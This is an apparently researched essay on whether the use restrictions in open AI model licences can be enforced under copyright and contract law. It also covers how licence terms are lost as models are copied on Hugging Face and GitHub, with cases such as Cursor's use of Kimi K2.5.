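The argument from databases is therefore too optimistic in one respect. A limit on how a database is used usually fails when a custodian or legislature changes its mind, and some limits have lasted for decades. Restrictions on a released model can fail even while its developer still supports them, because each user decides separately whether to obey.

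### Where the comparison is too gloomy

Someone can breach a model's terms without exposing anyone's records. ICE wanted the tax file because it showed where particular people lived, whereas a model can write a threatening letter using only what the sender types in about the recipient. A model that has memorised private data from its training material is an exception. *Foundation models in brief* warns that every version adapted from such a model could leak the data. Nobody could delete those records from all the copies, so in this respect the model would be worse than a database.

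Copying a released model does not spread records about particular people, as copying criminal records does. In the United States, courts and police create these records to process cases, and companies use them to sell background checks to employers and landlords. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, studied the records of 104 New Jersey residents and found wrong entries, misleading entries and data that people had no way of knowing about. Many of the residents gave up trying to challenge their records. A person can lose a job over such an entry years later, whichever copy it came from.

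Released models also lose value faster than databases, because a custodian keeps adding to a database, while a released model stays as it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a leading open model soon has better rivals. People who want the strongest tool for hacking will switch to a newer model, and defenders will have had time to study the old one. But for misuse that doesn't need the strongest model, such as writing threatening letters, Llama 4 Scout will be as capable in 2040 as it is today.

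Many uses that licences forbid are already crimes, as Stallman noted of fraud, so it often matters little if a licence term fails. But criminal law doesn't stop everyone. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Most of the government databases were repurposed lawfully, or officials could argue that they were. The closest parallels for released models are therefore restrictions on lawful uses, especially those governments want, such as surveillance, policing and military work. The record of the databases is a reason for pessimism about these restrictions, since a released model has no custodian who could refuse a new use.

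### An address and a ranking

Two breaches involving an immigration agency, one real and one hypothetical, illustrate how much depends on the custodian. In the real case, ICE received the addresses of 47,289 taxpayers in August 2025. In the hypothetical case, an agency takes a language model that its developer released under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids using the model for "immigration or asylum processes". The agency fine-tunes the model on old case files to predict which people with deportation orders are likely to go into hiding, and officers arrest the highest-ranked people first. The model wrongly ranks one man near the top.

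Before the IRS had sent any addresses, newspapers reported that the government wanted them, and the lawsuits then brought out the details. The IRS itself supplied some of the worst evidence. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026) reports that, shortly before asking an appeals court to lift the block, the IRS admitted it had shared some immigrants' data by mistake. Individual taxpayers may still not know that their data was shared. The law requires the government to notify them if it charges someone with a crime over the disclosure or proposes to discipline an employee, and neither is likely when staff followed an approved procedure.

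Nobody has a duty to tell the man about the model. The developer cannot see the agency's computers, and the agency has no reason to publish the model's name. He might learn of it if he challenged his arrest and his lawyer asked how the officers had chosen him, but the lawyer would still have to think to check the licence.

Section 7431 of the *Internal Revenue Code* lets taxpayers sue the United States when an official unlawfully discloses their tax information, either knowingly or through negligence. The minimum award is $1,000 for each disclosure. If everyone in the roughly 42,695 cases that Kollar-Kotelly identified sued and won, the minimum awards would total about $43 million. The government would argue that it misread the law in good faith, which is a defence, and each person has only two years after discovering the disclosure to sue. Organisations can sue too. Bloomberg Law's *U.S.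 District Court Prohibits ICE Use of IRS Data in Immigration Enforcement* (2026) reports that the Massachusetts court granted standing to four community groups that help immigrants with their tax returns.

The man on the list has no contract with the developer, so he probably cannot sue over the licence. He can challenge the arrest or the deportation under other laws, but those laws would apply equally if the agency had used a spreadsheet. The developer has a better claim under the licence but much less reason to sue, because the breach has cost it no money and a lawsuit against an immigration agency would be expensive.

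**What can a court order?** Kollar-Kotelly could stop the IRS from making further unlawful transfers and require it to give notice of any transfers it considered lawful. She could not order ICE to do anything because it was not a party to the case, and she declined to make the IRS try to have the addresses destroyed. Her *CTR PI Order* (2025) required the IRS to tell ICE in writing that the disclosure had been unlawful. In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, Talwani (2026) could restrain ICE directly because the plaintiffs had sued it as well.

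If the developer sued and the court were willing to enforce the licence, the court could order the agency to stop using the model and delete its copy. It could not stop the next agency through an order to the developer, as Kollar-Kotelly did through an order to the IRS, because the developer no longer controls who gets the model. Somebody would have to find and sue each user separately.

ICE still has the addresses but may not use them while Talwani's order stands, and they will become less accurate as people move. Bulk transfers from the IRS have stopped. Kollar-Kotelly cited an estimate that the IRS would lose $12 billion in revenue in a single year as people stopped filing returns, which gives future administrations a reason to keep the promise. But after the government lost its appeal in September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security promised to go on using "every lawful tool available"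 to find people with deportation orders (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

The agency with the language model would lose much less. It would have to delete one set of weights, but it could download a comparable model under Apache 2.0 the same day and fine-tune it on the same case files. This would not breach that licence, and the man could still be near the top of the list.

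## Whether model licences can be enforced

A developer that sues someone for misusing its model has to show which of its legal rights the user violated. Copyright is a stronger basis than contract because it binds everyone, including people who never saw the licence, but it helps only if the developer owns a copyright in the weights. A contract can restrict use even if nobody owns the weights, but it binds only the people who agreed to it.

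Suppose a developer publishes an image model under a licence that forbids impersonating real people without their consent. A hobbyist accepts the licence on the official download page, then uploads a copy of the model to another site without the licence. An advertising firm in Chicago downloads that copy, fine-tunes it on photographs of a local newsreader and publishes advertisements in which she seems to recommend a slimming pill. The newsreader can probably sue the firm under state law for using her likeness, but it is much less certain that the developer can enforce its licence against the firm.

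### Does anyone own the weights?

In the United States, copyright protects original expression by a human author, but not procedures, systems or methods of operation. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights do not qualify because they lack a human author and are functional. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but software sets the value of each of the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt for an image generator to instructions for a commissioned artist, which do not make the client an author. Henderson and Lemley think that engineers' control over the weights is at least as remote. They consider weights functional because they are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

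In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld copyright law's requirement of a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by a computer scientist's AI system. The ruling did not concern model weights, and Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent on them. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), people who work on open AI have not agreed whether standard open-source licences can govern weights at all.

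The best argument for copyright in model weights is their similarity to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Few people can read object code, but in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a federal appeals court held that copying it can infringe copyright. Someone who downloads a model also makes an exact copy of a long file of numbers. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of a program that people wrote, whereas weights have no human original. Their reply is convincing for a language model trained on much of the public internet, but less so for a small model whose maker drew all the training pictures herself and adjusted the training until the model produced the style she wanted.

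A developer could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. The editor of a poetry anthology can own the copyright in the selection without owning the poems. But the selection has to be creative, and in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory. Collecting whatever a program can find on the web is hardly more creative. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the weights reproduce even a careful selection, because some examples affect a model strongly and others barely affect it.

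A developer could also train its model to memorise a text that it wrote, then claim that the weights contain a copy. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the US Copyright Act does not settle whether weights are a copy of the works used in training, but they could be one only if someone could reliably reproduce the work from them. Few developers would want to win this argument, because some of the plaintiffs suing AI companies for copyright infringement also argue that the models contain copies of their work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) counted 100 copyright suits against AI companies in early April.

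European courts have disagreed about whether model weights contain copies of copyrighted works. In November 2025 the High Court in London found, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because they did not store them. The same month, a Munich court reached the opposite result about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The Munich court considered weights again in July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno, but its ruling is not yet final. The Munich approach does not help a developer enforce a model licence, because the lyrics in the weights belong to the songwriters.

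The EU also has a separate database right, which protects people who invest substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data, but it fits model weights badly. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing by itself. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that investment in creating data, as opposed to gathering existing data, does not count. And the right belongs to makers based in the EU, which excludes most of the large American and Chinese developers.

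British law is more promising for developers because it gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it. But nobody has established that this rule covers model weights, and the government has consulted on abolishing it.

A Chinese court has protected a model under unfair competition law, without deciding that it was a copyright work. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model on artists' drawings to turn users' selfies into cartoon characters. It sued Yiruike, the company behind the camera app B612, over a similar effect. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the judges found the two models' structure and much of their data nearly identical, and noted that Yiruike had offered no evidence of substantial differences. They ruled for Douyin on 31 March 2025.

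Unfair-competition law protects a developer's investment against a rival that copies the model. It would do little against the advertising firm, which does not compete with the developer. Henderson and Lemley expect US copyright law to block most such claims.

### Conditions and promises

If a court recognised copyright in the weights, the developer would still have to show that the forbidden use infringed it. A copyright licence is permission to do things that would otherwise infringe, such as copying and modifying. Some terms are conditions, which limit the permission, so anyone who breaks one is copying without permission. Other terms are promises, which lawyers call covenants. Someone who breaks one keeps the permission to copy, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

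The leading case on open-source conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that wrote free software for controlling model trains and published it under the Artistic License, an open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. A lower court treated these requirements as promises and refused to order Katzer to stop. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the licence allowed people to copy and modify the files "provided that" they met the requirements, which the judges read as conditions. Katzer may therefore have infringed Jacobsen's copyright, even though the software was free.

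*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) went the other way. Players of Blizzard's online game *World of Warcraft* had to agree not to use bots, programs that play the game for them. MDY sold a bot called Glider. Blizzard argued that a player who used it was outside the licence and infringed copyright whenever the computer copied the game into its memory. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the ban was a contractual promise, so breaking it did not infringe copyright. It also held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the conduct involves a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distributing. Otherwise, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by prohibiting it.

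The distinction between copyright infringement and breach of contract affects what the developer can win. A copyright owner can ask a court to order the infringer to stop and to hand over its profits. If the owner registered the work in time, it can instead of those profits ask for up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, without proving any loss. The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation, and the developer of the image model would struggle to show how much the slimming-pill advertisements had cost it.

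Under the reasoning in *MDY*, most use restrictions on models look like promises. Meta's policy for Llama 4 has users agree not to engage in a list of forbidden uses, much as Blizzard's terms did. One limit in the same policy is worded differently. Under the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licences, the rights to the models that read images "are not being granted" to people and companies based in the European Union. That wording withholds permission to copy, so a company in Paris that downloaded one of those models would be copying it without a licence.

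Developers can make compliance with use restrictions a condition of the licence, as BigCode did. This satisfies *Jacobsen* but not necessarily *MDY*, because a ban on impersonation, for example, has little to do with copying the weights. A termination clause can avoid this problem. Once Meta has ended someone's licence over a breach, any further copying is without permission, whether the broken term was a condition or a promise. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M has no such clause.

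The advertising firm could not escape a copyright claim by saying it never saw the licence, because copyright does not depend on agreement and the firm would have had no right to copy the model without a licence. It would do better to rely on the licence and argue that the ban on impersonation was only a contractual promise, and that the advertisements copied the newsreader's face, not the weights. The developer's best answer would be that the firm modified the model for a forbidden purpose, and copyright reserves the right to modify to the owner. Blizzard could not argue this because Glider did not alter the game.

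The developer would have a much simpler copyright claim against the hobbyist. Like Katzer, he distributed copies without the notices that the licence required.

### Who agreed to the contract?

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, and the main question is whether the user accepted the terms. American courts usually bind someone who clicks a button to accept terms, even if they haven't read them. Many courts will also bind a visitor who uses a website after seeing a prominent link to its terms, but they are more sceptical when the link is easy to miss. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller had only linked at the bottom of its web pages.

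Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, require people to accept their terms before downloading a model from the official page. Use policies that developers publish separately are weaker, because people who download a model may have no notice of them. Chae and colleagues add that Apache 2.0 does not allow for such a policy, since it grants broad rights to everyone who receives the work without requiring them to accept anything, and lists all the conditions for passing it on.

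The hobbyist clicked to accept the licence, so he has a contract with the developer, and he broke it by leaving the licence off his copy. But he may have no money, and a judgment against him would not stop the advertisements. The firm never dealt with the developer or saw its terms, so it almost certainly never agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley point out that courts dislike restrictions that follow a thing from owner to owner. Courts have sometimes enforced terms that come with software and appear to each new user, but the hobbyist's copy had none. The developer might have a claim against the firm if the hobbyist had acted on the firm's behalf, for instance if the firm had paid him to fetch the model.

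Cooley advises businesses to check the licensing history of weights they get through an intermediary. This is prudent for those businesses because a court might yet find copyright in the weights, but the advice does not give the developer a contract with businesses that do not check.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

A contract may fail even against someone who accepted it, because contracts are a matter of state law and section 301 of the US Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley explain that section 301 can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. If Congress has left facts free for everyone to copy, a company should not be able to restrict copying them through its terms of use. To decide whether section 301 overrides a claim, courts generally ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different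 in kind from a copyright claim.

The federal appeals courts, each of which sets precedent for its own region, disagree about whether agreement is enough of an extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD sold telephone listings on disc and charged consumers less than businesses, under a consumer licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the ban even though copyright did not cover the listings, reasoning that a contract affects only the parties to it while copyright affects everyone. Many other courts have followed this decision.

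The Second Circuit, which covers New York, takes a stricter view. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by displaying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics. In 2022 the court held that copyright law overrode the claim because it was an attempt to control copying. The Sixth Circuit has also rejected *ProCD*'s approach, and the Ninth may be moving away from it.

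In May 2024 William Alsup, a judge in California, proposed a broader test. The social network X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling X users' public posts. Alsup rejected the claims because X was using standard terms to create "its own private copyright system", which conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. He acknowledged that some state rules that burden copying, such as privacy laws, could stand.

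Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to fare worst, since these are closest to the terms that Genius and X tried to enforce. They think restrictions on harmful use have a better chance, because a court could view a ban on impersonation, for example, as protecting the person in the picture rather than controlling copies of the model. But they think Alsup's test might still defeat some of these terms, particularly vague ones or ones that mainly concern copying. A ban on infringing other people's copyright, which many developers include, would be odd to enforce by contract when the copyright owner can already sue.

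It is hard to draft a use restriction that can be enforced under both copyright and contract law. A copyright claim under *MDY* requires the restriction to be closely connected to copying or modifying the model, while a contract claim in New York is more likely to survive the less the restriction has to do with copying. A ban on making deceptive advertisements therefore suits a contract claim, which can be brought only against people who agreed to the licence. A duty to include the licence with every copy suits a copyright claim, which can also be brought against people who never agreed to it but requires the licensor to own the copyright in the weights.

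If the advertising firm had accepted the terms on the official download page, the developer would have a reasonable case in Chicago, where federal judges follow *ProCD*. In New York, the developer would have to persuade the court that the ban on impersonation was different in kind from copyright. It could ask either court for an order to stop the advertisements, but it might receive very little money.

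This is less of a risk for European developers. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a Dutch price-comparison site had used flight data from Ryanair's website in breach of the airline's terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that the limits EU database rules place on contracts apply only to databases that those rules protect. Ryanair had no special right in its data, so its terms could forbid more than those rules would have allowed. National contract law still applies, and a European developer would need the user's agreement.

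American computer-crime laws do not make model licences enforceable either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database for his work. Someone who downloads a published model also has permission to open the file, and Henderson and Lemley think that removing its safeguards is not hacking either. They add that the Copyright Office does not regard bypassing a model's safeguards as breaking a digital lock under copyright law.

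### The record so far

By 2024, developers had suspended some accounts on hosted services, but Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. In late 2026, there still appear to be no such suits over released weights. In its August guide, Cooley advises businesses to take licence restrictions seriously but mentions no case in which a court has enforced one.

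The nearest exception concerns a hosted service. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with its AI service, and a federal court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft could base its case on computer-crime law because the defendants had broken into accounts, which someone running a downloaded model does not need to do.

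Developers have sent legal notices instead. In March 2023 Meta asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a repository that helped people download the first Llama model, along with other users' copies of it (Meta 2023). Meta based the request on copyright. American law protects a site from liability if it removes the material, so sites have a reason to comply even though no judge has decided whether the copyright exists. But if the person who posted the material contests the notice, the site can restore the material after about two weeks unless the owner sues. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up once the model had spread and people began to contest its notices.

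A notice worked better in May 2026, when Meta's representatives wrote to the Heretic project, which makes software for removing refusals from language models. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's announcement, Heretic took down every altered Llama model in the repositories it controlled without a court order, while criticising how Meta had developed Llama. It also copied its code to a German site and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider. The summary does not say which term Meta invoked, so the dispute may not have been about a use restriction. Meta knew whom to write to because the project published its models openly under its own name.

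Some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, so cost does not explain the absence of lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers have more to lose than to gain by suing. AI companies collected much of their training data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. If one of these companies persuaded a court to enforce terms of use strictly, those websites could cite the decision against that company. Losing a lawsuit would also end whatever deterrent effect the untested restrictions have.

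Companies sue over limits on use when they have a signed contract and a commercial reason. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute between Fastcase, which supplied legal data, and Alexi, which used it in an AI tool that writes research memos. Their agreement allowed "internal research purposes", and the court will have to decide whether that includes training an AI system. Alexi argues that it does, and that Fastcase knew how it was using the data. The agreement dates from before most people had heard of generative AI, so its drafters probably never considered the question. Still, Fastcase knows who its customer is, and nobody disputes that Alexi agreed to the terms.

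### Why open-source licences do better

Courts have enforced open-source licences for more than twenty years. In 2004 a Munich court ordered the router seller Sitecom to stop distributing a Linux component without the source code and licence text that the GPL required. *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US case over an open-source licence, ended in a settlement in which Katzer agreed to pay Jacobsen $100,000. In 2024 a Paris appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay a small software firm, Entr'ouvert, more than €500,000 for breaking the GPL.

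The owners in these cases had an undisputed copyright because programmers had written the code. The duties were also clear, since Sitecom either supplied the source code or did not. A court hearing a case about a model, by contrast, might have to decide whether an advertisement counts as impersonation or satire. The owners could also prove the breach by examining a product that anyone could buy.

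They also had a reason to sue. A firm such as Entr'ouvert, for example, loses income when a large company uses its code without following the licence or paying for another one. The developer of the image model loses nothing comparable when an advertiser uses it to deceive the public, and the newsreader who is harmed has no rights under the licence.

Open-source licences also regulate the acts that copyright covers. Stallman objects to use restrictions on moral grounds, but not restricting use has also helped the GPL in court. Its duties fall mainly on people who distribute a program, and distributing one without following the licence is plainly an act that copyright reserves to the owner.

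Some terms in model licences work like open-source terms, including Meta's requirements to pass on the agreement and display "Built with Llama". Breaches of these terms are fairly easy to detect. Yuskeselieva's *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* recounts that in March 2026 Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, launched a model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An independent developer found the connection within hours in data Cursor's service sent back. Cursor's co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed it, and Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised partnership.

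Forbidden uses such as harassment and surveillance are much harder to detect than a missing notice or an unpaid fee. If a developer eventually wins a lawsuit over a released model, the case will therefore more probably be about a notice or a fee.

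## Whether terms stay with a model as it is copied

A use restriction reaches later users only if people copy a model's terms along with its weights. Flow-down clauses require them to do this, and outsiders can check whether they do because much of the copying is public. Hugging Face records which models people have derived from others, and GitHub hosts the code of many applications that use them. Researchers who compared the licences at each step found widespread licence drift, meaning that terms are lost or loosened as people modify a model and pass it on.

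### New labels on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with its licence and its parent, meaning the model they fine-tuned, compressed or merged to make it. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, the licence tags differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000.

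To find out which way licences changed, the team compared the 20 most common ones in pairs. They drew an arrow from Gemma to Apache 2.0, for example, because more Gemma models had Apache children than Apache models had Gemma children. They then looked for the ranking of the 20 licences that had the most of the 140 arrows pointing down the list. The best ranking fitted 132 of the arrows and 84% of the individual changes. If people had relabelled models at random, no ranking could have fitted much more than half.

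Seven of the top eight licences are Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL, which restrict use. Most of the bottom eight are permissive or copyleft. However, the ranking is based on the usual direction of change, not on strictness. Apache 2.0 ranks above OpenRAIL, so a change from Apache to OpenRAIL follows the ranking even though it adds a list of forbidden uses. The 84% is therefore not the share of changes that loosened the terms. The 14.98% also includes changes from one permissive licence to another, which remove no use restriction.

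The evidence is clearer for Gemma. Models derived from it most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's Gemma terms require anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But a licence tag can mislead, because it records only one licence. DeepSeek makes its distilled models by training other developers' models to imitate its own, and Chae and colleagues note that both the MIT licence and the original model's terms apply to the distilled models. A program that reads only the tag could miss the original model's terms.

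Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain much of the pattern. A child model's page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have pages labelled as automatically generated. Developers who let software write the page may never have thought about the licence.

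### From models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into finished software. They collected records of 1.6 million models but searched GitHub only for the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes". They kept only Python code that loads a model, not code that merely mentions one. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 repositories, the folders where developers publish their projects.

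The team sorted licences into categories and wrote rules for which combinations conflict. One category is AI-specific licences, which are written for AI models and often restrict use. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) broke these rules. In 109,214 of these, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the application also had one only 0.4% of the time.

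The team found that AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms but allow its own code to have a different licence, so a permissive licence on an application is not in itself a breach. For example, a company can publish its code under MIT and include a copy of the Llama licence in a separate file. The researchers' software scanned licence and notice files and could detect several licences in one repository, so it could have found such copies. Of the more than half a million licences it recorded for repositories, only 995 were AI-specific.

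Many of these programmers may have had no duty to include the terms. The search looked for code that refers to a model by its Hugging Face name. Such code usually downloads the weights when someone runs it, in which case the programmer has not passed on a copy. If the model is Llama, the person who runs the code still has to accept Meta's terms to download it from the official page. A company that ships the weights inside its product does pass on a copy, but the 35.5% figure combines both cases.

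The figure also depends heavily on the rules used. When the team tested the same links against the European Commission's rules for combining licences, only 3.2% failed, and 1.1% failed under rules from an earlier academic study. Neither set of rules was designed for AI-specific licences. If failures involving those licences are left out, about 5% of links fail under the team's own rules. The higher figure is a reasonable estimate of how often an application's files omit a restricted model's terms, but it does not show how often anyone was required to include them.

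Whether developers keep the licence notices is little guide to whether they misuse the model. A developer who builds a recipe app on Llama and omits every notice has not used the model for a purpose Meta forbids, while a debt collector could include the whole agreement and then use the model to harass people.

### Permissive labels without the licence

People neglect even the light conditions of permissive licences, so dislike may not be the only reason they drop use restrictions. Under MIT and Apache 2.0, anyone who passes on the work must include the licence text and keep the notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, another permissive licence, for these. Only 171 (4.2%) contained the full licence text, and 132 (3.2%) contained both the text and a copyright notice.

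One widely used model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labelled as Apache-licensed but does not include the licence text. The 907 applications that researchers linked to it therefore had no licence text to pass on. Even among 15 prominent publishers, only seven of 462 models and datasets had both the licence text and a notice.

Jewitt and colleagues then started from the few models that did have both and followed them into applications. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 such links (5.75%). The comparison ignored capital letters and punctuation but otherwise required the same wording, so it missed applications that credited the developer in other words. Some of the applications probably only download the model, as in the 2025 study. The sample was also limited to models with traceable training data, and just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face name any training data. They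 do not claim to know whether this limit makes the results look better or worse.

Of the permissively licensed applications on GitHub, 91.9% included the full licence text, a much higher share than for models. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the samples, because they identified an application's licence from its files but a model's from its label. In their wider collection, 39.8% of applications and 93.4% of models had no licence file. The gap is still large, and they attribute it to the design of the two sites. GitHub users expect a licence file among a project's files, while Hugging Face users choose a label for the model's page. Hugging Face asks for the file in its policy but does not enforce this.

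Missing licence text matters more for a model with use restrictions than for one under MIT. Most developers already know roughly what MIT allows, but nobody can tell from the word "openrail" which thirteen uses are forbidden.

### How a harassment clause disappears

Suppose Ana downloads a model under Google's older Gemma terms, which forbid harassment. She accepts them on the official page and fine-tunes the model on business letters. Her training software generates a page for the new model that lists Gemma as its parent. Ana chooses Apache 2.0 from the licence menu, as she does for all her work, and does not include Google's agreement. A careful reader could still follow the link back to Google's terms.

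Ben compresses Ana's model so that it runs on a laptop, then uploads it under a new name with her licence label. He leaves the field for the parent model blank, so nothing on his page leads to Google.

A small company builds Ben's file into a program that drafts messages to tenants. The company's lawyer sees "Apache 2.0" and approves. The company sells the program to a landlord, who uses it to write intimidating messages to a tenant he wants to move out.

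Google's harassment clause was meant to prevent this, but neither the company nor the landlord has heard of it. They never accepted Google's terms, so Google probably has no contract with either. Ana did break her agreement, though she only wanted to help people write letters.

Drift studies would miss most of this. Comparing parent and child models would show one change, from Gemma to Apache, when Ana uploaded her model. Ben's step would show no change even if he had named Ana's model as the parent, because both labels say Apache. The company's program would also pass the rules in the 2025 GitHub study, which allow a permissively licensed model in a permissively licensed application. Once someone attaches the wrong label, every later step looks compliant. The 35.5% figure therefore probably includes many programmers who owed no notice and omits products like this one.

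### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

People outside Cursor revealed that the company had built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local program that displayed each request, and saw a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

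The discovery depended on an oversight by Cursor. According to Fynn, the company had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it quickly did the same for Composer 2. If Cursor had renamed the model first, as Fynn advised, the traffic would have revealed much less.

A Cursor executive, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection within hours and said Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, names Kimi K2.5 as the base and says the team chose it based on tests of coding knowledge and other abilities.

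It is less clear whether Cursor broke the licence. Moonshot AI added one condition to the MIT licence for its earlier K2 model and kept it for K2.5. In the published K2 version, commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, including products that use a derivative, must prominently display the model's name. Cursor was probably above the revenue threshold, since VentureBeat gives its valuation as $29.3 billion, and it did not credit Kimi at launch.

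But Cursor got the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, as part of the partnership that Moonshot had authorised. In a post that Dataconomy reproduces, Robinson also said Cursor was following the licence. If Fireworks had negotiated its own terms with Moonshot, the display condition may not have applied to Cursor. Outsiders would need to see those terms to judge whether it did.

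The condition is easily lost even when nobody tries to hide it. The software site SourceForge lists its copy of Kimi K2.5 simply as "MIT License". ScanCode LicenseDB includes the condition in full in its entry for the K2 licence but categorises the licence as "Permissive". A company whose software sorts licences by category could therefore approve Kimi without anyone reading the condition in the licence's last paragraph.

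Moonshot changed its licence with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, notes that Moonshot no longer calls the licence a version of MIT. It requires hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in twelve months. It isn't known whether the Cursor affair prompted the change. Placing the condition on large hosts is sensible because they are few and advertise the models they offer, whereas a company may never mention the model its product is built on.

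Cursor's larger problem was political. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported in April that two US House committees had asked Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. The inquiry specifically targeted Composer 2, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees' joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November, found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was "hard to track". Cursor may now drop such models because of the geopolitical risk, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

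### Keeping the terms attached

Hugging Face could refuse uploads without a licence file, or automatically copy a parent model's terms to any model that names it. Uploaders could avoid the second rule by leaving the parent out, and only 29.6% of models name one now. But the uploaders behind all 320,065 links in Laufer and colleagues' data had named the parent, including those who changed the licence. Most of them were evidently not hiding anything, and an automatic rule would suit people like Ana, who had just clicked the usual option.

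Automatic checks could help application developers. The 2025 GitHub study includes a prototype called LicenseRec, which compares the licences of a model and an application and suggests alternatives. It found at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. That would correct many labels, but the program relies on the labels it receives, so it would treat Ben's copy as an Apache model.

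Documents that list a product's ingredients have the same weakness. Software companies already use such lists, called software bills of materials, and standards bodies are extending them to AI models. Chae and colleagues propose a similar "heritage" section for model pages, which would name the models a new one came from. Either would have shown the tenant-messaging company what it was buying if Ana and Ben had filled it in. Cursor knew where its model came from but left that out of the announcement, so a voluntary list might not have changed anything there.

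McDuff and colleagues have suggested fingerprinting, which does not rely on the uploader's honesty. The simplest fingerprint is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. It would catch an exact copy under a new name, but any fine-tuning or compression changes the code. A developer could instead train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then ask that question of any product it suspects of using the model. This works only if the model still gives the answer after further training. Composer 2 would be a hard test, since about three quarters of the computing power used to train it went into further training on top of Kimi.

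Researchers can also look for signs of a model's ancestry in its weights. Laufer and colleagues cite work that found larger weights in models nearer the top of a family tree. This approach needs access to the suspect model's weights, so it could work on Ben's public upload but not on Composer 2, which Cursor keeps on servers.

If the fingerprint worked, Google could use it to find Gemma in the tenant program and send the company Gemma's terms. The company could then add a ban on harassment to its contract with the landlord. Unlike Google, the company knows who its customers are and can close an account when a tenant complains.

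## Whether developers keep their own restrictions

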